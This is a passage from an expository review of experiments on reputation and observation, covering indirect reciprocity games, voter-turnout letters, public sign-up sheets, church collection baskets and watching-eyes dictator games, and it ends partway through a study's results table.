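Engelmann and Fischbacher report results for individuals in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (2009). They recruited 80 students in Zurich for five sessions, each with 16 people and 80 rounds. In each round, the computer paired the players at random and made one player in each pair the donor. The donor could pay 6 points to give the other player 15, and each point was worth a tenth of a Swiss franc.

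A player's score was the number of times he had helped in his last five turns as a donor. For the first 40 rounds, half of the players had a public score, which donors saw before deciding whether to help them, and the other half had a private score. After round 40 the two halves swapped and everyone's score started over. The players knew all this from the beginning. A player with a private score could still see the public scores of others, so he could reward people for their reputation without having one himself.

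| Experiment and condition | Reputation at stake | No reputation at stake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semmann and colleagues, name with a reputation first | 63% | 44% | 19 points |
| Semmann and colleagues, name with a reputation second | 66% | 48% | 18 points |
| Engelmann and Fischbacher, recipient's score public | 74% | 37% | 37 points |
| Engelmann and Fischbacher, recipient's score private | 69% | 32% | 37 points |

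Donors in Zurich helped about twice as often when their own score was public, and they helped more often in public in all five sessions. The gap is about twice as large as in the experiment with two names. One likely reason is that later partners in Zurich saw no record of a private choice, whereas a student using the second name still had a record within the public goods rounds.

These payoffs give a *c*/*b* of 6/15, or 0.4. At any moment half of the players had a public score, so the average chance that a donor could see a recipient's record was 0.5, which is above the threshold. But reputation could support helping only during the 40 rounds in which a player's score was public, not throughout the game as one would expect from the average alone.

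Players seem to have understood very well how their public score affected their earnings. Engelmann and Fischbacher calculated what each public score was worth, given how often donors helped people with that score. Four helps out of five was the most profitable, at an average of 2.4 points per round, compared with 1.9 for a perfect record and 1.4 for three out of five. Four was also the most common public score. Players with a public score helped more often when it was below four and less often when it was above. Players with a private score made no such adjustments, and the most common private score was zero.

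#### How many people switched

Engelmann and Fischbacher sorted the 80 players by comparing each person's helping rate in the two halves of the game. The middle two rows below are derived from their totals by subtraction.

| How the player behaved | Players | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never helped with a private score, helped several times with a public one | 20 | 25% |
| Helped at least twice as often with a public score, but not in the group above | 23 | 29% |
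| Helped more often with a public score, but less than twice as often | 21 | 26% |
| Did not help more often with a public score | 16 | 20% |

A quarter of the players helped only when it could pay. Nearly everyone in the next two groups, which made up just over half of the players, helped under both conditions but more often when it could pay. The last group combines people who helped about equally under both conditions, people who helped more in private and people who never helped, and the published paper does not separate them. At most 20% of the players never helped.

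The 80% figure probably overstates how many people change their behaviour for the sake of reputation. Each player was a donor only about 20 times in each half, so nearly half of the people with no interest in reputation would help more often in the public half just by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the complete switchers. A person who refuses about 20 times in a row and then helps several times, or does the reverse, has probably responded to the change of conditions.

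#### Help that could not earn anything

Donors with private scores still helped about a third of the time. They helped more often when the recipient had a better public score, and never helped a recipient who had helped only once in his last five turns. Engelmann and Fischbacher call this pure indirect reciprocity, because these donors rewarded people for helping others even though they could gain nothing by it themselves. They probably weren't trying to teach the others to be generous, since their helping should then have declined as the end came nearer and there was less to gain from a lesson. Helping declined only in the last two rounds, and then mainly among players with public scores.

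Donors' preference for recipients who had been generous bears on the dispute about why dictators give in private. A sense that some people deserve help would explain this preference, but a wish to do something rather than nothing, or a simple preference for giving money away, would not. However, donors also helped in 32% of cases when neither player had a public score, and so had no record by which to judge what the recipient deserved.

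The software recorded every choice, even when scores were private, and Engelmann and Fischbacher accept that some players may have wanted to look good to the experimenters. If so, fewer people would have helped in a fully double-blind version. The experiment might also have exaggerated the gap in helping between public and private scores. Everyone knew that scores would be public for half of the game and private for the other half, which could have suggested to some students that they were supposed to behave differently.

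Concern for reputation led donors to help more, but it also made them discriminate less between generous and mean recipients, which weakened the reward for being generous. A donor with a public score had a reason to help almost anyone. Later donors could see how often he had refused but not whom, so refusing a mean recipient would lower his score as much as refusing a generous one.

#### Who earned the most

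Players who at least doubled their helping in public and paid little attention to what recipients had done earned the most, at 1.23 times the average for their session. Players who rewarded good records, and who changed their own behaviour little or not at all when their score became public, earned only 0.69 times the average. The theorists Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein had predicted in 2001 that people who help only to protect their own score could invade and take over a population of people who favour recipients with good scores. Twelve of the 80 players closely resembled the predicted invaders, because they never helped in private and did not clearly favour recipients with good scores.

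The other eight complete switchers did favour players with good scores. They helped only when it could benefit them, but this rewarded the generous and gave others a reason to be generous too. A system of reputations can therefore depend partly on people who would not help anyone in private. The top earners were the 23 players who at least doubled their helping in public and did not clearly favour good scores. Engelmann and Fischbacher infer that players like these would eventually drive out everyone else if success in this game determined who survived. That is a reasonable inference about the game, but people in real communities can often find out why someone refused to help, and these players could not.

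### Partners who see only part of the record

Engelmann and Fischbacher compare a player with a private score to a visitor in a small town, who stays long enough to hear the local gossip but leaves before anyone can spread gossip about him. Many people are in that position some of the time. A builder, for example, may have regular customers who all know one another and also do single jobs for people passing through. The builder knows which customers will talk about the work.

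Someone who judges a person by reputation may be badly mistaken about how that person behaves in private. In Zurich, donors helped about 70% of the time in public and about 35% of the time in private, so a partner who saw only their public choices would have expected about twice as much private help as they gave. A donor who switched completely helped four times out of five in public and never in private. A longer public record would not have corrected the partner's error, because it would only have given a more exact estimate of how the donor behaved in public.

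Donors in Zurich did not seem to hold a missing record against anyone, helping recipients with private scores only about five percentage points less often than those with public scores. This made some sense, since every player had a private score for half of the game and having one was no evidence of bad character. However, players did help less while their own scores were private. None of these experiments let players choose what to reveal. Where people can choose, a missing record is more suspicious, because those who behaved badly have the most to gain from hiding it.

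Partners can also share what they know about a player, and people seem to accept a reputation earned elsewhere. Semmann (2003), in *Human Cooperative Behavior*, a doctoral thesis that collects several of the German experiments, reports that players gave a reputation from another group the same weight as one from their own. In another of the experiments, players could give money to one another and, separately, to the children's charity UNICEF. The experimenters had secretly instructed six students always to give to UNICEF and six others never to. Other players refused to help the UNICEF donors 30% of the time and the non-donors 52% of the time. But each mark given to UNICEF brought back only about 33 pfennigs in extra help, so donors still lost money by giving.

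Ten partners who pool what they know still know nothing about an encounter that none of them saw or heard about, and they may disagree about the same person. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, a review of the theory and experiments, Nowak and Sigmund (2005) point out that gossip can help a group agree on who deserves help but can also spread false rumours. When people hold different opinions of the same player, mistakes about what someone did can undermine cooperation.

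The problem is harder in groups, because a contribution to a common pot benefits undeserving players as well as deserving ones. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to public goods games with three or more players. Under the most robust rules in the model, a player in good standing contributes if all the others are in good standing too, and withholds if exactly one is not. Someone who behaves well only in public could always count as being in good standing. In the model, mistakes that give people an undeserved good reputation make defectors harder to identify, and a record that omits private refusals would have a similar effect.

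In Nowak and Sigmund's model, such a person would have a reason to help in private if he could not be sure which acts would stay private, so not every act would have to be public. With the Zurich payoffs, he should help whenever he thinks there is more than a 40% chance that later partners will find out, but the players in Zurich knew that the chance was zero.

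## Voting records sent to neighbours and sign-up sheets that show names

The players in Zurich knew they were in an experiment and knew exactly which of their choices later partners would see. In ordinary life, people have only a rough idea of who might find out what they did, and anyone who does may live next door for years. In several field experiments, researchers changed what neighbours or fellow churchgoers could learn about one another, then counted votes, signatures or coins.

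Voting is well suited to studying the effects of being watched because American public records show whether someone voted, but not how they voted. Most people probably never check their neighbours' records, so a letter that lists those records makes voting much more observable.

### Four letters to Michigan voters

Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, used letters of this kind before Michigan's August 2006 primary election. From a sample of 180,002 households, they randomly chose about 20,000 to receive each of four letters. They posted the letters eleven days before the election and sent nothing to the other 99,999 households.

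All four letters told people to do their civic duty and vote, and the civic duty letter added little else. In the "being studied" letter, the researchers wrote that they would check public records to see who had voted, but promised not to contact anyone or disclose what they found. The household letter had a chart of everyone registered at the address, with "Voted" or a blank beside each name for two elections in 2004, and the researchers promised to send an updated chart after the primary. The neighbours letter added the records of people living nearby, so recipients could infer that their neighbours would see theirs.

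| Letter | What it added | Turnout | Rise from this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.7% | |
| Civic duty | A reminder to vote | 31.5% | 1.8 points |
| Being studied | Researchers will check who voted | 32.2% | 0.7 points |
| Household | The household's own records | 34.5% | 2.3 points |
| Neighbours | The neighbours' records too | 37.8% | 3.3 points |

The total rise of 8.1 percentage points (a ratio of 1.27 and an odds ratio of 1.44) is almost the same as the invented gap in the honesty box example. But 1.8 points of it came from a reminder of a norm, which people could act on whether or not anyone was watching. Comparing the neighbours letter with the civic duty letter gives a fairer estimate of the observation gap, 6.3 points.

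Being studied by strangers added the least, and the evidence for that effect is also the weakest. This fits Barmettler and colleagues' finding that people in laboratory games behave much the same whether or not the experimenter can identify them.

The further increases in turnout from the household letter and then the neighbours letter are harder to interpret, because each letter changed more than the audience. People who live together often know whether the others vote, so the household letter may have worked partly by showing recipients any elections they had missed. The neighbours letter also told recipients how often other people on the street had voted, so some may have voted because their neighbours did rather than because their neighbours would find out. To separate these two motives, Gerber and colleagues would have needed a letter that showed the neighbours' records but kept the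 recipient's private.

Gerber and colleagues left out everyone who had not voted in November 2004, along with most people who were likely to vote by post or to prefer the Democratic primary, which had few real contests. Everyone who received a chart therefore had at least one "Voted" beside their name. People who never vote have no such record to keep up and might react differently.

#### Duty and exposure in one inequality

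Gerber and colleagues describe the decision to vote with an inequality. In a simplified form, a citizen votes if

*pB* + *D* + *aπ* + *kπD* > *C*

*p* is the chance that a single vote decides the election, *B* is what the citizen gains if the preferred candidate wins, and *C* is the time and effort voting takes. Since *p* is tiny in a large electorate, *pB* is close to zero, and something else must explain why millions of people vote. One possible explanation is *D*, the satisfaction of doing one's duty, which needs no audience. Another is exposure, which depends on *π*, the chance that others will learn whether the citizen voted, and *a*, how much that matters to him. A reminder of civic duty should raise *D*, and a chart sent to the neighbours should raise *π*.

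The term with *k* allows the two motives to affect each other. If *k* is negative, publicity reduces the satisfaction of voting out of duty, and a conscientious citizen could become less likely to vote. Gerber and colleagues tested this by treating frequent voting in five earlier elections as a sign of a strong sense of duty. Frequent and infrequent voters responded about equally, once the analysis allowed for the fact that percentages move less near 0 and 100. So *k* seems to be close to zero, although the measure is crude, since people also vote often because they enjoy politics or live near the polling station.

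#### Resentment

Heavy-handed demands can provoke people to do the opposite, which psychologists call reactance. Gerber and colleagues cite research in which people littered more after reading "don't litter" than after reading nothing, and more still after "don't you dare litter". The Michigan letters clearly raised turnout on average, but some people may have stayed at home out of annoyance. Many recipients of the neighbours letter rang the number printed on it and demanded to be taken off the mailing list.

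Campaigns still had a reason to copy the mailing, because each extra vote cost $1.93 in printing and postage, compared with roughly $20 for a typical door-to-door campaign.

### The neighbours letter in a hard-fought election

Other researchers soon repeated versions of the household letter, and its effect held up in a variety of settings, according to *Social Pressure and Voting* (Rogers, Green and colleagues, 2017). Rogers and colleagues knew of no published test of the neighbours letter after 2008, although one political group had sent millions of copies. They therefore studied a campaign that used it in June 2012, when Wisconsin voted on whether to remove its governor, Scott Walker. The sample was 664,020 registered voters who probably supported Walker's opponent, and a random 5% of them got no letter.

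Turnout was 65.4% without a letter and 1.0 percentage point higher with one. Both experiments were so large that chance can't explain the difference between an increase of 8.1 points and one of 1.0.

The Wisconsin letters had a smaller effect partly because of who received them. About 42% of the sample had a better than 90% chance of voting anyway, so a letter could hardly change what they did. Among people with a 40% to 60% chance, who were the easiest to influence, turnout rose by 3.6 points. That is less than half the earlier effect in Michigan, where the odds ratio of 1.44 would raise a 50% chance of voting to about 59%.

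Rogers and colleagues can't say which of several other differences mattered. Wisconsin voters were receiving a flood of other political mail. Unlike the Michigan mailing, the letters didn't promise an updated chart or carry a heading that asked recipients to imagine their neighbours knowing whether they had voted. Two versions attacked Walker and two were nonpartisan, but all four had about the same effect.

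Five months later, in the presidential election of November 2012, recipients were still 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote. This implies that about four in ten of those who had voted in June only because of the letter voted again. Rogers and colleagues checked whether campaigns had contacted June voters more, but found too little extra contact to account for the effect. The turnout figures don't show why it lasted. The June voters may have come to think of themselves as people who vote, which would be an effect of self-image, or they may have remembered that their records were public, which would be an audience effect. The Michigan letters had lasting effects too, although *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary of that experiment by the research centre J-PAL, suggests that a presidential contest later overshadowed the social pressure.

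The campaign received 2,162 emails and other messages in response to the letters, about one for every 300 households, and those that Rogers and colleagues could read were indignant. The messages overwhelmed the campaign's staff. Each extra vote in June cost about $52 in letters, not counting the time spent dealing with angry recipients and the press.

### Signing up by name or by number

Voting records are already public. *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment* (Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) describes a California experiment that instead created a public record, using sign-up sheets, and varied only whether they showed names. The researchers worked with the electricity company Pacific Gas and Electric, which wanted customers to let it turn down their air conditioners remotely when demand was dangerously high. This is a large public goods game in which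 each volunteer puts up with a little discomfort and everyone on the grid benefits from fewer blackouts.

Residents of 15 homeowners' associations got a letter asking them to sign up on a sheet posted in a shared space, usually beside the mailboxes. Some residents had to write their name and flat number, while others wrote a code from their letter that didn't identify them to their neighbours. None knew they were in an experiment.

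| Residents | Signed up by code | Signed up by name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All who got the standard letter (1,408) | 3.0% | 8.8% | 5.8 points |
| Of these, in apartment buildings (582) | 4.8% | 11.4% | 6.6 points |
| Of these, in houses (826) | 2.4% | 3.8% | 1.4 points |
| Of these, owners (1,015) | 2.4% | 9.9% | 7.5 points |
| Of these, renters (393) | 4.5% | 5.9% | 1.4 points |
| Letter that did not mention the public benefit (1,005) | 6.1% | 8.6% | 2.5 points |

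Showing names on the sign-up sheets almost tripled participation, but more than nine in ten residents still did not volunteer. The neighbours letter in Michigan raised turnout by only about a quarter, yet it changed the behaviour of more people in every hundred than the sign-up sheets did.

Yoeli and colleagues also offered some residents $25 for signing up, which had been the company's usual policy. The money raised participation by only about 0.9 points. They estimate that the company would have had to offer $174 to match the effect of names, if the response to money rose in proportion to the amount. The effect of names was therefore nearly seven times that of the $25, mainly because the $25 had so little effect. A reprint of the article, *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (2014), gives the same multiple, but the abstract of the 2013 version has "over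 four times", which does not match its main text.

#### Was it reputation?

Yoeli and colleagues argue that people signed up to protect their standing with neighbours they would meet again. If so, showing names should have a larger effect in apartment buildings, where neighbours run into one another, and among owners, who tend to stay longer. The effect was larger in both groups, and the effects for houses and renters were too small to distinguish from zero. However, people were not randomly assigned to own or rent, and the sheets in apartment buildings were usually in more conspicuous places. Adjusting for past electricity use, missed payments, ethnicity and other characteristics did not weaken the pattern, but it could not remove every difference between owners and renters.

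A further test used letters that presented the programme as a new service and left out the benefit to others. Yoeli and colleagues expected names to matter less in that case, since neighbours would have no reason to think badly of someone who declined. The gap shrank from 5.8 points to 2.5, though the evidence for a real difference is weak (p = 0.098). People who signed by name volunteered at almost the same rate with either letter, 8.8% and 8.6%. The gap shrank because people who signed by code volunteered twice as often when the letter did not mention the public benefit. A theory of reputation does not obviously predict that. Perhaps an appeal to the common good puts some people off unless they can get credit for answering it, or perhaps the 3.0% rate among people who signed by code after the original letter was partly chance, in which case the headline result overstates the effect of names.

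Neighbours who shared a mailbox area also shared a sheet, so the experiment compared groups of neighbours rather than 1,408 independent people. A sheet with names may have encouraged imitation, since residents could see that someone they respected had signed. Nobody recorded whether neighbours later treated volunteers better, as happened to generous players in the helping games. The results are therefore good evidence that people care who sees their name, but weaker evidence that they expect anything in return.

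An audience also has to care about the behaviour it sees. In an American laboratory experiment, students contributed heavily to a common pot when partners in a second game could see what they had done. When researchers repeated the experiment with students in Romania, contributions did not rise, because the players did not penalise those who had kept their money.

### Open baskets in Dutch churches

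Churchgoers choose what to give every week, whereas the voters and electricity customers chose only once, so an experiment in churches can show whether the effect of an audience lasts. Soetevent (2005), in *Anonymity in giving in a natural context*, ran one in 30 Dutch Baptist churches for 29 weeks in 2002. The churches normally passed round closed bags, into which people could drop a coin unseen. The experiment randomly assigned each collection either a bag or an open basket, which let people see what their immediate neighbours gave and how much was already in it.

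Most services had two collections. The first was for the parish, and open baskets had no detectable effect on it. The second was usually for an outside cause, such as the national Baptist federation, missionaries or Amnesty International, and open baskets initially raised it by about 10%. Soetevent cites a much larger rise, about 35%, from Andreoni and Petrie's laboratory game with photographs. This difference would be expected if audiences generally have smaller effects outside the laboratory.

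The effect then faded. Soetevent's estimates imply a rise of about 5% in weeks 7 to 18, a fall of about 4% in weeks 19 to 24 and a rise of about 2% after that. Over the whole period, baskets raised the second collection by roughly 4%. The churches kept holding collections after the experiment, so the decline can't be a response to an approaching end, as it might be in a laboratory game. Churchgoers may have got used to the baskets, or learned that nobody commented on what they gave.

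Soetevent offers several reasons why baskets affected only the second collection. Most churchgoers also supported the parish by bank transfer, so anyone who gave little to the parish collection could claim to have paid already. Giving to outsiders may also look more unselfish. Or people may have given more because they could see others' gifts, rather than because they were being watched. If those who know a charity well give generously, others may conclude that it deserves support.

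He also split the second collections by cause. Baskets initially raised giving by about 8% when the collection was for an outside cause and by about 4% when it was for the church's own projects, and only the first figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the two effects differ, so the evidence that the cause matters is weaker than the evidence for a difference between first and second collections.

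Three churches counted their coins separately. When they used baskets, the proportion of €2 coins rose by 15% to 31%, and coins of 20 cents or less became rarer. One of the three counted only collections for the parish, and baskets did not increase parish collections overall. Some people may have replaced a handful of small change with a single large coin that was worth no more but looked better in a basket.

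### Rewards that everyone can see

If people do good partly to look good, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model, paying them in public could backfire. Observers who know about the payment can't tell whether someone acted out of kindness or for the money, so they learn less about how much the person cares. Payment should work better when nobody is watching, because it does less harm to the person's image.

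An experiment with 161 Princeton undergraduates supports this. Each student could raise money for a charity by pressing two keys in turn for up to five minutes. The rate started at one cent per pair of presses and gradually fell. Some students also earned the same amount for themselves. In the public version, students afterwards had to tell everyone in the room which charity they had worked for, how much they had raised and whether they had also earned money for themselves.

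| Working for the Red Cross | In private | In public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay for the student | 517 pairs | 900 pairs | 383 pairs |
| Pay for the student | 737 pairs | 814 pairs | 77 pairs |

Without pay, students did about 74% more work when others would hear about it. Pay increased their effort in private but not in public, where effort fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. The students were physically able to do more, since another group offered large cash bonuses averaged 1,290 pairs of key presses. When the money went to the National Rifle Association, which most Princeton students disliked, an audience made no significant difference to unpaid effort, so the students were not just showing off how fast they could press keys.

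Each version had only about 20 students, so the exact numbers are uncertain. A follow-up at a university gym, where 151 people cycled for charity, found the same pattern, with pay adding about half a mile in private and nothing in public. But the organisers introduced pay only in the last weeks, when different kinds of people may have taken part. Both experiments suggest that a reward and an audience together can achieve less than the sum of their separate effects, though neither shows that payment reduces good deeds overall. The $25 offer in California may have had less effect for the same reason among residents who signed by name.

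### Who pays for the exposure

An increase in votes or donations doesn't measure how people feel about having others see their record. Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, developed a way to put a money value on these feelings and applied it in experiments on exercise and charitable behaviour. Public recognition motivated people in all of the experiments, but while high performers benefited significantly from it, low performers were made significantly worse off. Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, re-analysed the experiments in which classroom, laboratory and online participants performed a task, and reproduced the original results.

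The balance of pride and shame probably depends on how organisers publish the information. The Californian sheet listed only volunteers. Over 90% of residents were not on it, so a missing name revealed little, and people who signed could feel proud without embarrassing many others. A voting chart, by contrast, also lists the people who stayed at home, with a blank space beside each name.

Of every 100 Michigan voters who got the neighbours letter, about 30 would have voted anyway, 8 voted because of the letter, and 62 did not vote and could expect their neighbours to find out. There were nearly eight such non-voters for each extra vote. In Wisconsin, where only one person in a hundred voted because of the letter, there were about 34 for each extra vote.

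## Pictures of eyes in laboratory giving games

The watching-eyes effect is the claimed rise in prosocial behaviour when people see a picture of eyes but nobody is watching. Voting charts and sign-up sheets let real neighbours see what someone had done, but a picture of eyes doesn't, so it should make no difference to a person who thinks carefully about who can find out. If the effect is real, it could explain some of the giving in double-blind dictator games. People may react automatically to signs of an audience, even when they know there isn't one.

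Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler tested this idea in *Nobody's watching?* (2005). Students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played anonymous dictator games on computers. The desktop background showed either stylised eyes or meaningless text, according to *Subtle Cues and Economic Games* (Sparks, 2010), a master's thesis that reviews the early studies. Some students also wore earmuffs, which muffled the sounds of other people. The earmuffs seemed to reduce giving, but the difference could be due to chance. The effect of the eyes was clearer, with almost twice as many students giving something when eyes were on the screen, although their choices were just as anonymous.

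### Two claims in one result

Nettle, Harper and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *The watching eyes effect in the Dictator Game* that Haley and Fessler had reported two effects, a higher average gift and a larger share of people who gave anything, and that later researchers often tested only the first. Among the original 124 participants, the odds ratio for giving something was 3.35, and the standardised difference in the average gift (*d*) was 0.30. Chance can fairly easily produce a *d* of 0.30 in a sample of that size, so even the original evidence was weaker for larger gifts than for more people giving.

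Nettle and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 118 students at Newcastle University. Each student sat alone behind curtains with £5 in coins and two envelopes, one to take away and one for "a random student". Posters on the walls asked people not to eat or drink in the cubicle. The posters also showed a pair of eyes for 69 of the students and the university's logo for the other 49.

| | Logo | Eyes |
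|---|---|---|
| Gave something | 63% | 80% |
| Gave more than half | 22% | 9% |
| Average gift among those who gave | £2.44 | £1.98 |
| Average gift among everyone | about £1.54 | about £1.58 |

More people gave when the posters showed eyes, but the average gift hardly changed, because fewer people gave very large amounts. Nettle and colleagues suggest that eyes make people avoid extremes, so that they look neither mean nor foolishly generous. In Haley and Fessler's earlier experiment, gifts also varied less in front of eyes. But in Nettle and colleagues' experiment, the share of people who gave differed by 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about zero to 33. The students who saw eyes also rated their decision as no less anonymous than the others did.

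To get a more precise answer, Nettle and colleagues combined their data with those from the six earlier dictator games with eye pictures that they could find. Of the 887 participants in the seven studies, 79.4% of those who saw eyes gave something, compared with 73.4% of those who did not (odds ratio 1.39, confidence interval 1.02 to 1.91). The average gift was practically the same in both groups (*d* = 0.04).

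This was the best evidence for the effect in laboratory games, but it was fragile. The interval for the odds ratio only just excludes 1, the value that would mean no effect. The odds ratios in the individual studies ranged from 0.29 to 3.35, and three of the seven were below 1. Nettle and colleagues also added up the participants across the studies, although the studies differed in how many people gave when no eyes were shown. One experiment took place on the internet and another in the dark.

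In the largest of the seven studies, whether eyes had a significant effect depended on the choice of control group. Nichola Raihani and Redouan Bshary had reported finding no effect of eyes in this online experiment. Nettle and colleagues found that 90.2% of participants shown eyes gave, compared with 79.9% of the control group, a significant difference (p = 0.02). Adding participants who had seen pictures of flowers to the control group, which is also a reasonable choice, raised the p-value to 0.07.

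Another weakness of the pool was that it contained only published studies. If researchers more often publish experiments that find an effect, a summary of published experiments will exaggerate it. Sparks's thesis reports three experiments with economic games in which participants who saw eyes were no more generous than those who saw landscapes, and in one they were significantly less generous.

### Two larger summaries

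In 2017, Stefanie Northover and three colleagues published two larger meta-analyses, one of the amount people gave (26 experiments, 2,732 participants) and one of the share who gave (27 experiments, 19,512 participants). Neither found a significant effect of eyes or similar cues. Fradera (2016), in *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that “Big Brother” eyes boost generosity*, gives the effect sizes as 0.03 and 0.13. If the second figure is the logarithm of an odds ratio, a usual scale for pooling yes-or-no results, it corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.14. That would be a much smaller effect than the earlier pooled estimate of 1.39, though within that estimate's confidence interval.

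Northover and colleagues included only studies of generosity, not of littering, theft or voting. In an account for SPSP, Northover describes most of these studies as dictator games or as experiments in which people were paid to take part and could then donate some of the money to charity. In a blog post, *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) adds that the participants knew they were in an experiment, which ruled out his own study of an honesty box in a coffee room.

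Others have objected that the selection of studies was too broad. In *Is the Watching-Eye Effect a Fluke?* (Oda, 2019), the psychologist Ryo Oda argues that eyes may have less effect when real people are nearby, and that researchers can't know who was nearby when participants made their choice online or in a classroom. Both meta-analyses included such studies, though Oda concedes that nobody knows whether leaving them out would change the result. The three online giving experiments he lists from the years around the meta-analysis found no benefit from eyes either.

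### An experiment with a real audience as well

A picture of eyes is supposed to work because it resembles a real observer, so Rotella, Sparks and colleagues compared pictures of eyes with a real audience in *No effect of ‘watching eyes’* (2021). They preregistered the experiment by publishing their predictions and planned analysis in advance. The 355 participants, all students at two Canadian universities, came in groups of four to six, and each divided $10 with another student.

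One group saw a blank computer background, and a second saw stylised eyes just before deciding. Both groups decided anonymously. Students in the third group wore lanyards with large numbers and knew that the experimenter would write everyone's number and decision on a board at the end of the session. They could therefore expect the others in the room to know who had made each decision.

Giving did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.36). Students whose choice was public agreed more strongly that someone was watching how much they gave (3.64 on a seven-point scale) than students who saw a blank screen (2.74) or eyes (2.39). Students who saw eyes did not report feeling more watched than those who saw a blank screen, but they answered a few minutes after the game, so a brief feeling might have passed by then.

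The result for eyes is more convincing than the result for the real audience. The experiment had a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one that two of its researchers, Adam Sparks and Pat Barclay, had found in an earlier experiment. But the students were already very generous. They gave $4.06 on average, and the median gift in every group was $5, which few people exceed in this game. In the two private groups combined, 53.6% gave half, compared with 62.4% in the public group. The gap is about 9 points, but with groups of this size the confidence interval runs from roughly minus 3 to 20. The data are therefore consistent with an observation gap as large as the one among Michigan voters.

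This also limits what the experiment can show about eyes. If real observers hardly change how much people give in a particular game, we shouldn't expect a picture of eyes to change it much either.

### Conditions that might rescue the effect

The studies disagree, so several researchers have suggested that eyes work only under certain conditions. Statisticians call such a condition a moderator.

#### A brief glimpse

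People may notice pictured eyes at first and then learn to ignore them because nothing happens. In 2013 Sparks and Barclay found that players in a dictator game gave more after a short exposure to eyes but not after a long one, and a meta-analysis of earlier experiments showed the same pattern. Length of exposure is one of the better-supported influences on the effect of eyes, because it has a plausible mechanism and evidence from more than one experiment.

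The pattern did not hold up well. In *No effect on condemnation of short or long exposure to eye images*, Sparks and Barclay looked for it in how harshly people judge wrongdoing, but neither short nor long exposure had an effect. Northover (2014), in a master's thesis, also found no effect of briefly shown faces on moral judgements. Judging a stranger is different from giving away money, but Rotella and colleagues measured giving. They adapted Sparks and Barclay's procedure, kept the eyes hidden until just before the decision, and also found no effect.

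#### A visible norm

If pictures of eyes make people afraid of breaking a rule, they should affect giving only where people think generosity is expected. Kawamura and Kusumi tested this with 139 Japanese students in *The norm-dependent effect of watching eyes on donation* (2017). Each student earned 1,000 yen for taking part and, sitting alone at a computer, could give up to 500 yen of it to the Red Cross. The screen showed an invented average donation for the previous eight participants, either 438 yen or 38 yen. For half of the students, the program window also shrank at that moment to reveal a pair of eyes.

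Pictures of eyes raised the odds of a larger gift by a factor of 3.42 when others had supposedly given 438 yen, but made no difference when others had supposedly given 38 yen. This pattern fits the idea that people give in front of eyes to avoid a bad reputation, but the difference between the two situations was only just significant (p = 0.049). An earlier experiment, which suggested different norms by filling a collection jar with large or small coins, had found that eyes worked equally well with both.

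Kawamura and Kusumi preregistered a second experiment and ran it online with 400 people. This time participants gave effort instead of money, by typing strings of digits to earn donations for the Red Cross. The researchers told each participant that others had typed an average of either 43 strings or 3. People who saw the higher number did much more work, but pictures of eyes had no effect with either number (odds ratios of 1.05 and 0.96).

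The change of task leaves some room for doubt. Breaking the norm saved people only a little typing, and nearly everyone did some work, so perhaps they would have followed it without any eyes. Kawamura and Kusumi suggest this explanation, but they also accept that their first result may have been a false positive. Otsubo, Masuda and Yamaguchi later ran a preregistered experiment with 1,408 Japanese adults, reported in *“Watching Eyes” Do Not Strengthen the Behavioral Intention of Donating Blood*. Half of the participants first read an essay on why giving blood matters. Eyes did not make people more willing to give blood, whether or not they had read the essay. The experiment measured only intentions, which take no effort to state, but it was more than ten times as large as Kawamura and Kusumi's first.

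#### Less generous people

Someone who already gives half has little room to give more, so perhaps only selfish people respond to being watched. Rotella and colleagues tested this using a questionnaire that many of their students had completed earlier in the term, in which they chose between ways of dividing imaginary points. The researchers classed 118 students as "prosocials", who preferred equal shares, and 71 as "egoists", who preferred more for themselves.

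The prosocials gave $4.33 on average and the egoists $3.29. The planned test found no sign that eyes or publicity affected the two kinds of people differently (p = 0.74). Rotella and colleagues then combined the blank-screen and eyes groups and compared private with public choices. The egoists gave significantly less than the prosocials in private ($3.09 against $4.26) but not in public ($3.62 against $4.46).

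The difference between egoists and prosocials shrank only from $1.17 to $0.84 when giving was public, and a direct test of that change gave p = 0.58. The results therefore do not establish that publicity made the egoists behave like the prosocials. One difference can be significant and another not, even when the two are nearly the same size. The comparison also cannot show whether pictures of eyes had an effect, because the "private" group included the students who had seen eyes. An error in the questionnaire had left Rotella and colleagues unable to match many students to their answers, so they had little chance of detecting a moderate difference.

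#### Real partners

In some experiments with eyes, participants had no live partner, which might make the situation feel artificial. *Watching eyes effect on prosocial behaviours* (Lv, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments on a platform that connected participants in real time. Dictators who saw eyes gave more than those who saw flowers, both in the laboratory and online.

Eyes made no significant difference in the other three experiments. These used a trust game, a prisoner's dilemma and an ultimatum game, in which the recipient can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. People in these games have to think about what the other player will do, so a picture plausibly matters less. The two positive results are recent and agree with each other, which makes them the best current evidence for the effect in the laboratory. They don't show that real interaction is what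 makes the effect appear, though, because all five experiments had it and three found no significant effect. The dictators in the studies by Haley and Fessler and by Nettle and colleagues also gave their money to real students. Lv and colleagues call for further replications.

#### Imagined eyes

*Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger* (Lv, Zhang and Shen, 2025) used imagined eyes instead of a picture. Participants spent a minute imagining that a pair of eyes was watching them, imagining a flower in bloom, or emptying their minds. They then played two games, with 27 or 28 dictators in each group.

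| | Eyes | Flower | Empty mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 42.9 | 42.1 | 48.2 |
| Offers to help a charity accepted, out of 24 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 9.2 |
| "Someone is watching me", from 1 to 7 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 3.4 |

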